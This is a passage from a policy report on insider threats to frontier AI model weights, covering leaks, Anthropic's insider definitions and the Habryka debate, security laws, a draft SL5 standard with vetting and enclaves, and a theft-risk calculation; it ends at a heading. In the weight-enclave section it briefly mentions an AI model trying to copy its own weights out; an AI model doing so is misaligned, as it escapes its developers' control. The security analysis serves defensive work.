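Sharp's colleagues discovered his intrusion, but identifying him depended on an internet outage. Twitter, Trenchant and the Air National Guard learned of their problems through outside events or warnings. The Akhters allegedly did obvious damage. OpenAI quickly identified its suspect with cameras, but it hasn't publicly explained what led it to look behind the television. None of these cases gives much reason to think that covert copying of the weights would trigger an alert in time.

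Model weights may be harder to steal over a network than documents because they are much larger. Prosecutors said Ding took more than 2,000 pages. If each page were a 100-kilobyte PDF, the total would be about 200 megabytes. Sending that over a link limited to 1 Mbit/s would take 27 minutes, compared with 93 days for a terabyte of weights. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, as Williams did with hacking tools.

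Controls on weights don't protect the kind of information Ding stole, which could still help someone who has stolen weights. His files described how to connect thousands of chips into a system that trains and serves large models, and a thief with little experience would need to work some of that out.

### Leaks of weights

xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but its description of what Li took refers more broadly to "cutting-edge AI technologies". OpenAI has said it has no sign that Alfozan took weights, and the government's case against Ding concerned hardware and the software that runs it.

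Weights have leaked in other ways. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA language model, and about a week later someone posted the files online. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. In January 2024 a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. These are the two leaks RAND counted.

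Mistral's leak was an insider case in the broad sense, because the employee who leaked the file worked for a customer with authorised access to it. Stricter vetting at Mistral or its cloud provider would not have prevented the leak. The closest equivalent today is an air-gapped model in a customer's own building, where encryption and attested hardware would do more than vetting to stop someone from making a usable copy.

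Both leaks became known because someone published the files. A spy would keep the copy secret, and a developer that discovered the theft might have commercial or national security reasons not to announce it. Thefts by intelligence services, which the strictest controls are meant to prevent, are therefore the most likely to be missing from the public record.

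## What AI developers promise about insiders at cloud companies

Outsiders can't inspect how a developer guards its weights, so they depend largely on its public promises. Most of these promises are in frontier safety policies, in which developers explain how they will manage the worst risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has been unusually specific about insiders, and its wording led to a public argument over whether an engineer at Amazon counts as one.

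### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set requirements through AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's Security Levels. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as biological ones.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the standard in full. Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, including those by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". A footnote then split the risk from insiders in two:

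- Basic insider risk comes from an insider with no access, lasting or temporary, to systems that process model weights.
- Sophisticated insider risk comes from an insider who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with insiders working for a state.

ASL-3 used "sophisticated" to describe an insider's access rather than their skill. An unskilled engineer who could request temporary access would count as a sophisticated insider, and a trained spy in the accounts department would count as a basic one. ASL-3 therefore promised least about the people who could copy the weights most easily. It left out insiders like Nickolas Sharp, who stole from Ubiquiti using his own administrator credentials.

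Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company worried mainly, at this level, about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak (a prompting trick that defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause that than a theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't change the risk much.

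The first argument doesn't account for a thief who publishes the weights. A single upload lets anyone download an unguarded copy, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. The second argument is reasonable for a short list of trusted employees, but each cloud partner adds people to it.

Anthropic still protected itself against the people it had excluded. Any employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also wrote that outside partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, code review by several people and "insider threat protections". That is the closest it came to a public promise about cloud staff, but it didn't explain how it decides whether a partner's controls are equivalent.

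### Five steps to a broken promise

In November 2025, Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Oliver Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong, the forum where he posted the argument. Two people from Anthropic replied: Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky. The argument goes like this:

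1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. The "insiders" it excluded are its own staff, so employees of cloud companies remain in scope.
3. Anthropic sends ASL-3 weights to many ordinary data centres at all three companies.
4. A team with a senior executive's backing would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines there.
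5. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights.

Habryka is right that Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams without exempting its partners. The policy did exclude roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks on unknown software flaws. He doubted that this exclusion covered the cloud companies, because including them would make it hard to keep the number near ten. The exclusion may fit them better than he thought, since Google has a well-known team that finds such flaws, but Anthropic's staff relied on the insider exclusion instead.

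Most of the discussion was about what "insider" means. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", which supports Habryka's narrower reading. Karnofsky pointed to a US government definition that he thought supported a broader meaning, and security specialists often count anyone with authorised access as an insider. Habryka estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights.

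Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to systems that process them. The difference matters a great deal for data centre staff:

| Person | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders (Habryka) | Cloud staff are insiders too, using the policy's wording | Cloud staff are insiders too, but only authorised access to weights counts (Karnofsky) |
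|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic recruiter with no access | Protected against | Protected against | Protected against |
| Anthropic engineer who can request the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| AWS technician who can open a serving machine but has no permission to access weights | Protected against | Excluded | Protected against |
| AWS engineer authorised to access stored weights | Protected against | Excluded | Excluded |

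Karnofsky thought Anthropic had promised to stop the technician after all. He said his impression was that Anthropic could do so, but that this wasn't his call and he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Clinton said Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, and that he couldn't discuss particular partners.

### What an executive could reach

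Claude does run in ordinary commercial regions, so the factual dispute is about physical access. Habryka suggested that an executive's team could alter the access logs, or redirect the traffic for a new server to a machine it controlled. One commenter replied that being able to stand beside a server doesn't mean being able to read what is on it. The commenter cited AWS's Nitro System, which gives operators no way to reach customer data, and NCC Group's favourable review of it.

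This answer addresses the threat from an engineer at a keyboard well, but it addresses the threat from a team that can open a server and use tools on it poorly, because NCC Group didn't review physical security. It also overlooks an executive's authority over staff. AWS writes the serving software on Bedrock, so a sufficiently senior person might be able to direct both the engineer who changes the software and the colleague who approves the change. Each extra person involved could report the scheme, though, so it is much harder to keep secret than a theft by one technician.

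Habryka thought that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack could get the weights out. He cited as evidence the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential inference, which recommends protections that most data centres lack. Readers can fairly infer that Anthropic didn't have all of these protections everywhere, but the recommendations don't show which ones were missing, and partners could have adopted some of them privately. Another commenter believed that the model already ran in protected memory, with keys released only when needed, but offered no more proof than Habryka did.

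Habryka is probably right on this point, since nobody has shown that current AI chips would withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. But his phrase "without too much difficulty" may be an overstatement, because a large model runs across many chips and the attackers would have to read all of its parts without anyone noticing.

The weakest part of the scenario is the motive. Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur, argued on Twitter that getting caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it, and could send executives to prison. Habryka himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. All three have also invested in Anthropic, so a theft would damage their own investment.

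Anthropic's promise concerned how well it could resist this type of attacker, so an unlikely motive doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept it. Motive does matter a lot for the actual security of the weights. A foreign intelligence service bribing or threatening a technician is a more plausible threat than an executive stealing the weights, but Anthropic had expressly put insiders compromised by a state out of scope.

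### Whether a Top Secret cloud vouches for a commercial one

In an earlier thread on the same subject, a commenter asked why anyone should doubt the cloud companies' insider controls when those companies host Top Secret data for the US government. Habryka answered that most copies of Claude are in normal data centres.

Some of the protection in classified regions carries over to commercial ones. A company that hosts classified data has experienced security staff and must run an insider threat programme, and AWS can use the same hardware designs in both kinds of region. But by default, a commercial region has none of the controls that set a classified region apart: staff who are cleared citizens, isolation from the internet and restricted buildings. The required insider threat programme is also mainly about cleared employees, so it may not cover engineers in a commercial region.

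High standards in one cloud region don't necessarily carry over to others. Microsoft was already authorised to run OpenAI's models on Top Secret data while it was still using digital escorts for its IL4 and IL5 systems. Since its standards didn't carry over even to the next government region down, they are weak evidence about security in a commercial region.

Habryka conceded that Anthropic's position was "not wholly inconsistent". He asked the company to exempt the major cloud companies openly, use a word other than "insider", or at least define the word. His reading fits the policy's text more naturally, and a customer reading it in 2025 would probably have expected protection against cloud staff. It has not been proven that Anthropic lacked that protection. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

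### From definitions to goals

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, most recently in July. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but in the rewrite it stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls, which it found too rigid. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

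Its strongest statement about insiders is in its recommendations. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not cause a catastrophe much more easily by using its models. Anthropic counts chief executives among these insiders and recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4. That is far more ambitious than ASL-3, which did not cover such insiders. But Anthropic's description of the controls mentions only employees and contractors, so it is still unclear whether "other insiders" includes AWS engineers.

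Anthropic (2026) sets out its own plans in a separate roadmap, last updated in October. By January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines in them, because it is building its own data centres. These goals should reduce insider risk where Anthropic controls the building or the logs, but it controls neither on Bedrock.

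In February, Anthropic was also considering a study of whether confidential computing could protect a model throughout its research and development, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). That would have been more useful against cloud staff, but by April the company had chosen two other projects. One was a prototype of an isolated research network. Anthropic later said that its work on the prototype had focused on how much isolation would reduce productivity, not on physical security. The company now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

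Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the roadmap contains "public goals" and no real commitments, and that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as good. This criticism is largely right about insiders. Habryka could build a case in 2025 because Anthropic had named the attackers it would resist, and critics today have much less to compare with its conduct. Karnofsky's defence was that nobody can know in advance, at that level of detail, which promises will reduce risk most. That uncertainty is a sensible reason to revise a definition, but it is a weak reason to have no definition at all.

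### Who checks Anthropic

Anthropic does most of the checking itself. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve regular reports on the risks from its models. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This review is probably Anthropic's best opportunity to demand better insider controls from a cloud company, but outsiders don't see the result.

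Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. This reporting process is only for Anthropic's own staff, so an engineer at AWS or Google would have to raise concerns another way.

An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked. Anthropic must also commission an external review of a risk report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Its trustees can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic looks for reviewers who are experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but that expertise is of limited use for judging whether a technician in a partner's data centre could copy model weights.

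In 2025 Anthropic held several certifications that required audits, and it hired specialists to attack its systems. The audits cover Anthropic's own security programme, and cloud companies commission separate audits of theirs. No single public report covers the weights as they move from Anthropic to a cloud company.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, commits the company to security controls for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field. These controls include layered defences, access limited to what each person needs, and regular outside audits. An internal group of safety advisers reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

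OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything like Anthropic's division of insiders by access. This avoids disputes over definitions but makes its promise about cloud staff less clear, even though its models now run in both Microsoft's and Amazon's government regions. A customer could reasonably read "only the access they need" as applying to everyone who handles the weights or only to OpenAI's employees.

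Google DeepMind ties its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's security levels (SLs). Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommended about SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL3 is the lowest level RAND intends to protect against insiders, so a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks could meet Google's recommendation without being secure against a determined employee. Google's general controls on its staff may well be stronger than SL2.

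Google's position is simpler in one way, because it both trains Gemini and owns the cloud. An engineer in a Google data centre is a Google employee, and so an insider by any definition. Whether another company's staff count as insiders is a question only when Google installs Gemini in a customer's building.

### What the law adds

Company policies are voluntary, but GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

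California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased" model weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording avoids the LessWrong dispute, because a thief at AWS must be either internal or external. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, but a narrower reading would cover only models not yet on sale and so exclude every model on Bedrock.

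SB 53 sets no minimum standard for insider controls, so its effect depends on what each developer promises. Developers can be fined for breaking precise promises, which gives them a good reason to write vague ones. Anthropic keeps its binding promises in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers how it protects model weights. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

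The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer sold a frontier model to a foreign government, the developer might never have to report it under this law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have required developers to report a theft of weights that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act closer to California's and probably removed that provision, but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's.

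The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under the Code's security chapter, a developer must state which attackers it defends against, which must include insiders. It must also run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access.

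| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must describe how it secures weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must vet people who can reach weights | No | No | Yes |
| Must report a theft that has hurt nobody | No | Probably not | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a security breach |

The vetting rule raises a version of Habryka's problem, because an AWS engineer is not Anthropic's employee or, in the ordinary sense, its contractor. A cautious developer would require the checks in its agreement with AWS. Otherwise, the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2026, might have to decide whether "contractor" includes a cloud company's staff.

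All three sets of rules apply to the company that develops a model, not the company that hosts it. Google and Amazon have duties for their own models, but Anthropic has the duty for Claude and can pass it on to a host only through a contract. The Pentagon's planned AI security framework would also cover hosts, but only for the models the Pentagon acquires.

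## A draft standard against insiders recruited by states

In 2025 Anthropic put insiders working for a state out of scope, and its position has changed little since. Its August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no frontier developer had adequate protection, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also cites a December *Financial Times* report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the lowest level at which RAND expects protection against insiders. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. An outside assessor could easily miss controls that a company keeps private, but Anthropic's own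 report also suggests that its protection against insiders is inadequate.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a voluntary standard meant to stop insiders recruited by states. Thiergart and colleagues released it as a preliminary draft (version 0.1) in March 2026.

### The task force and its attacker

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements include Jason Clinton, who defended Anthropic's policy against Habryka's criticism, OpenAI's head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. These contributors don't necessarily endorse the text. In March the list, which was still incomplete, included nobody from Amazon or Microsoft,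 whose staff and buildings would have to meet many of the rules if developers kept SL5 models there.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the draft standard therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and a vetting system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

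The assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their techniques are years ahead of anything public, and their government has spent decades building access to other people's systems. Such an attacker could offer one engineer $20 million, which is 2% of the maximum budget.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind a developer close to automating AI research. They argue that such a developer's model is worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. The draft is therefore an awkward fit for partner clouds. It forbids any connection between the protected network and outside networks, so a model on Bedrock's commercial service couldn't comply. A classified region comes closer because it is isolated from the public internet. Each developer decides which of its models need SL5, so it could keep selling the others as usual.

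The draft uses IL6 as its starting point. The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes IL6 as four sets of rules combined: FedRAMP High, a control set for national security systems, an overlay for classified information and the Pentagon's additions. SL5 changes some of these controls and adds new ones. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet published the full mapping between the two, so a provider with an IL6 region can't look up what else SL5 requires.

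### Five sensitivity levels

Under the draft, a company gives every position one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL), based on access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. The company reviews the levels every year and whenever someone's duties change significantly.

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources that private employers can lawfully use. Vetting and obligations then increase with the level:

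| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Questionnaire and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Questionnaire and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel, acknowledging dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Interviews as at SenL-4 | Also special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

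The company rescreens ordinary employees (SenL-1) every 18 months and custodians (SenL-5) every 13 months. That is a small difference given how much more harm a custodian could do, but both intervals are much shorter than the five years between updated questionnaires for defence contractors. A promotion to a higher level or a worrying alert also triggers a new screening.

Monitoring between screenings ranges from periodic criminal record checks at the lowest levels to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most sensitive systems. If warning signs appear, the company can suspend access. Of the earlier cases, these measures would probably have helped most with Teixeira, whose supervisors had seen warning signs.

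The draft also limits what a fully vetted person can do alone. At least one approver of any operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. The other approver can apparently hold a lower level, which makes staffing easier but gives a recruiter a less thoroughly vetted target. Two authorised people must be present in a secure zone at all times, and only SenL-5 staff may enter one without an escort.

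These rules make it harder to follow RAND's advice to keep the number of people with access small. Keeping two custodians in one zone around the clock takes 336 working hours a week. That requires nine people on 40-hour weeks, or eighteen for two sites, before allowing for holidays.

The draft's escort rule creates another staffing problem. Secure zones include every room from which staff can reach the SL5 network, even an office in San Francisco. A SenL-4 researcher would need a SenL-5 escort while working at a desk there. Developers would probably respond by promoting many researchers to SenL-5, which would partly defeat the purpose of keeping the group of custodians small. A better rule would require the highest level for rooms that hold weights and a lower one for rooms where researchers only send requests to a model.

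### Weight enclaves

A weight enclave is an isolated part of the SL5 network that holds the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. It includes whole racks of machines for training the model, running it or studying its internal workings, so it is much larger than an enclave in confidential computing, which is a protected area of memory.

Each weight enclave must fit inside one building. Staff can't write and run code interactively in the enclave, so an engineer such as Sharp couldn't simply open a command line and copy the weights. The enclave runs only approved software, and a researcher's program for examining the weights must first pass tests outside it and receive a cryptographic signature.

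The physical rules come from standards for rooms where US officials handle some of their most sensitive intelligence. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors. The walls block sound and radio signals, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. The racks also need shielding, because an attacker may be able to learn about a computation from the electromagnetic signals it gives off.

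Different enclaves can't connect directly over a network. Suppose a developer has one enclave in Virginia and another in Texas, and wants to copy a model between them. Under the draft, the transfer might go like this:

1. A SenL-5 custodian and a second approver authorise the copy.
2. The system encrypts the weights and writes them to a drive.
3. Authorised staff carry the drive to Texas under guard.
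4. Custodians there load it into the second enclave.

The developer should make sure that nobody who carries the drive can also release the key.

Limiting outgoing traffic also changes how a company uses its own model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a less capable model carry it out. Removing the reasoning saves bandwidth, but staff who supervise the model would have to read it inside the enclave.

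The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider. It doesn't yet include specific measures against this, though the same barriers should make it harder.

### IL6 and SL5 compared

| | IL6 in a partner cloud | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | Sensitivity of the government's data and the reach of possible damage | Access to protected models and critical infrastructure |
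| Who needs vetting | Cloud staff with access, and managers of the service | All of the company's staff, and outside developers' personnel |
| Who investigates | Usually DCSA | The company or a firm it hires |
| Who makes the decision | The government | The company |
| Records | SF-86, federal files, fingerprints and credit reports | Private SF-86 and lawful private-sector sources |
| Interviews | Always at Tier 5, otherwise mainly to resolve questions | At the top two levels |
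| Later checks | Continuous vetting and updated questionnaires | Rescreening every 13 to 18 months, plus monitoring |
| Citizenship | U.S. citizens only | Not settled |
| Who approves the building | The government | The company's security chief or site security manager |

SL5 is better on the first two rows for protecting weights, because it starts with the developer's original file, which IL6 doesn't cover. It also avoids much of the argument over who counts as an insider, because a technician's access matters more than who employs them.

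IL6 is stronger than the draft where the government investigates and decides. A company that writes the rules and certifies its own building may be tempted to overlook a problem that would delay a valuable model. The draft lists self-certification among its open questions. An outside accreditor, even a private one, would help if the developer couldn't easily replace it with a more lenient competitor.

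A cloud provider could run weight enclaves with staff who hold government clearances, while the developer supplies one approver for each operation on the weights. This would combine the government's access to records with the developer's interest in protecting its own model.

### Whether a company can vet against a state

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited", although they consider their system the strongest approximation of government clearances that companies can manage alone. A company can check court records, buy a credit report and call former employers, but it can't search intelligence files. Even if the CIA knows that an engineer's business partner works for a foreign spy agency, a private investigator may interview five referees without finding out.

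Interviews also work less well when an intelligence service has helped a recruit practise the answers. The draft relies on dual authorization partly for this reason.

The SL5 Task Force may already be changing its approach. Its *Personnel Screening*, which seems to be a later working version of the screening rule, no longer mentions the Private SF-86. It describes a formal government partnership as the strongest path and includes a second that uses the SenL system without the government. The original draft names three ways to involve the government.

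The first is through classified contracts. According to RAND, an applicant for a clearance needs a government sponsor and a work-related need for classified information. A developer's weights normally aren't classified, so guarding them doesn't create that need. A contract that required custodians to work with classified information might, but the government generally clears only citizens, so many researchers would still be ineligible.

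Information sharing would be quicker to arrange. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The deadline fell in early October. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government keep sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access.

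The third option is a new law that lets the government investigate people because of their access to weights, whether or not they work on a federal contract. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where federal law requires FBI fingerprint checks for people who enter commercial plants unescorted. A similar law for weight custodians would need to cover only people who can copy a full model or approve someone else's request to copy it.

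Information sharing looks like the best first step because it needs no contract and could include non-citizens. But agencies would have to be willing to tell a private company that one of its engineers is a risk.

### Speed, hiring and civil liberties

Clearances take too long to meet the task force's six-month target. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* described DCSA's investigations in early 2026 as the fastest in over a decade, but ClearanceJobs reports that the whole Top Secret process takes 243 days for contractors. A developer that wanted cleared custodians would have to choose them well before deciding to activate SL5.

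The enclaves would slow research even more. Researchers would have to wait for tests and signatures before running code on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites, as some companies do, may be impossible under their rules. Few companies will adopt the rules voluntarily if a rival keeps its old methods and releases models months earlier.

The draft leaves open how to screen staff at foreign offices and people who aren't U.S. citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It supports deeper checks for the few people who can move raw weights but opposes presuming that every foreigner is a risk. It favors looking at conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there. This is fairer than screening by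 nationality and probably more accurate, but immigrants would still have to explain far more of their lives than most people born in the United States.

California law also restricts how companies investigate workers. An employer that hires an outside firm to do so must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get the worker's written permission and let the worker request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't share "a counterintelligence assessment" with a candidate. Just Security suggests that Congress override these procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

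Lyons is right that showing a suspected spy the evidence could reveal how investigators found it. But an innocent engineer who can't see the evidence can't correct a mistake in it, such as a foreign bank account that belongs to someone with the same name. The employer can't either if the government sends only a recommendation. People refused a government clearance can generally appeal, and a private system that relies on secret findings should offer something similar, perhaps through a cleared reviewer from outside the company.

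The Private SF-86 would require even an accountant with no access to weights to disclose sensitive personal details, and the company would have to store all the answers. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background records on about 21.5 million people. A developer's collection would be much smaller but much more useful for choosing an engineer to blackmail. Requiring the full questionnaire only for staff at SenL-3 and above would protect the privacy of ordinary staff and give hackers less to steal.

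Thiergart and colleagues also wonder whether all the monitoring they propose would be lawful in California and in Illinois, which has strict rules on biometric data such as fingerprints. Restrictions on custodians after they leave could also cause trouble in California, which largely bans agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Developers have reason to want such restrictions, because several of the thefts described earlier came shortly before a move to a rival.

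### Secrets that fit in a person's head

A later RAND report covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. According to the report, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so a rival that stole two years' worth of insights could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

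Bandwidth limits can't stop this kind of theft, since a valuable idea may fit in one sentence. The traditional defence is to divide research into compartments, so each person learns only what their work requires. An engineer who improves training data, for example, wouldn't learn the details of a new architecture. A spy in one team could then reveal only that team's methods.

Compartments also have limits. Google restricted its most sensitive files to staff who needed them, but Ding was one of those staff. Researchers find many improvements by combining ideas from different teams, so strict compartments could slow the progress they are meant to protect. Compartments make the most sense for a few unusually valuable methods that the company hasn't yet used widely.

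The SL5 draft covers research ideas and software as well as weights. A developer can choose which of the draft's strict building rules to apply, depending on whether it wants to protect only weights and keys or ideas too. Soundproof walls, for example, do little to protect a terabyte file of weights but help a lot when someone explains a new training method aloud.

### A national programme and Section 1513

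*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for a national effort to make SL5 possible. Its author, Sella Nevo, led RAND's 2024 study of model weights. The programme would cover hardware, software, personnel, buildings and work that supports all four. Like the task force, Nevo wants to give the country the option of SL5 without requiring every developer to adopt it now.

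A public programme makes sense for personnel because companies can't access government files no matter how much they spend. Incentives are also mismatched, because a developer that locks down its research bears all the delays, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise face a hostile state with a stolen model. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that developers could do much more and should be required to. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility.

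The Pentagon's planned AI security framework under Section 1513 could turn some of these ideas into contract terms. The law lets the Secretary decide what contractors must do about insiders, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the framework yet.

The Secretary could adopt the draft's most useful feature and base vetting on each person's access to weights. An AWS engineer who can decrypt a model for the Pentagon would then need the same vetting as an Anthropic engineer who can copy the original. The Pentagon would also have to offer government checks. Otherwise, contractors would run into the same limits on private vetting.

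Even a strict framework would miss the models that worry the task force most. Section 1513 covers AI that the Pentagon acquires, but a developer close to automating its research may keep its best model for internal use.

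## How the controls combine: a worked calculation

A provider can vet staff more deeply, exclude some by nationality, give fewer people access, or require two people to act together. A small probability model roughly estimates how much each step helps. The inputs are invented unless the text names a source, so the results can be used to compare controls but not to predict how often thefts will happen.

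### One thief or two

Suppose n people can each copy the weights alone, and each has the same chance p of turning in a given year, whether for money, for a cause or under threat. If one person's decision has no effect on anyone else's, the chance that nobody turns is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one person does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 people and p = 0.001, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18% a year.

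If copying the weights takes two people, a single turned employee cannot copy them alone. The chance that exactly one person turns is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.16389. Subtracting this and the chance that nobody turns from 1 gives the chance that at least two people turn: 1 − 0.81865 − 0.16389 = 0.01746, or 1.7%.

| People with access | Yearly chance that each turns | Risk if one person is enough | Risk if it takes two |
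|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.001 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200, with better vetting | 0.0005 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 20, with better vetting | 0.0005 | 1.0% | 0.005% |

Vetting that halves p roughly halves the risk from a lone thief, while cutting access from 200 people to 20 reduces it about ninefold. Both steps reduce risk more under a two-person rule, because the risk then depends roughly on the square of np. Halving p cuts the risk to about a quarter, and cutting access to 20 people reduces it more than ninetyfold. Twenty is probably near the practical minimum, since the draft SL5 standard's staffing rules would require eighteen custodians for two sites.

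These are yearly figures, but weights need protection for more than a year. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, says in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that a threat that is unlikely on any given day can become very likely over time. Over five years, a yearly risk of 2.0% compounds to 9.5%, and a yearly risk of 18% compounds to 63%.

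### Looking for a realistic p

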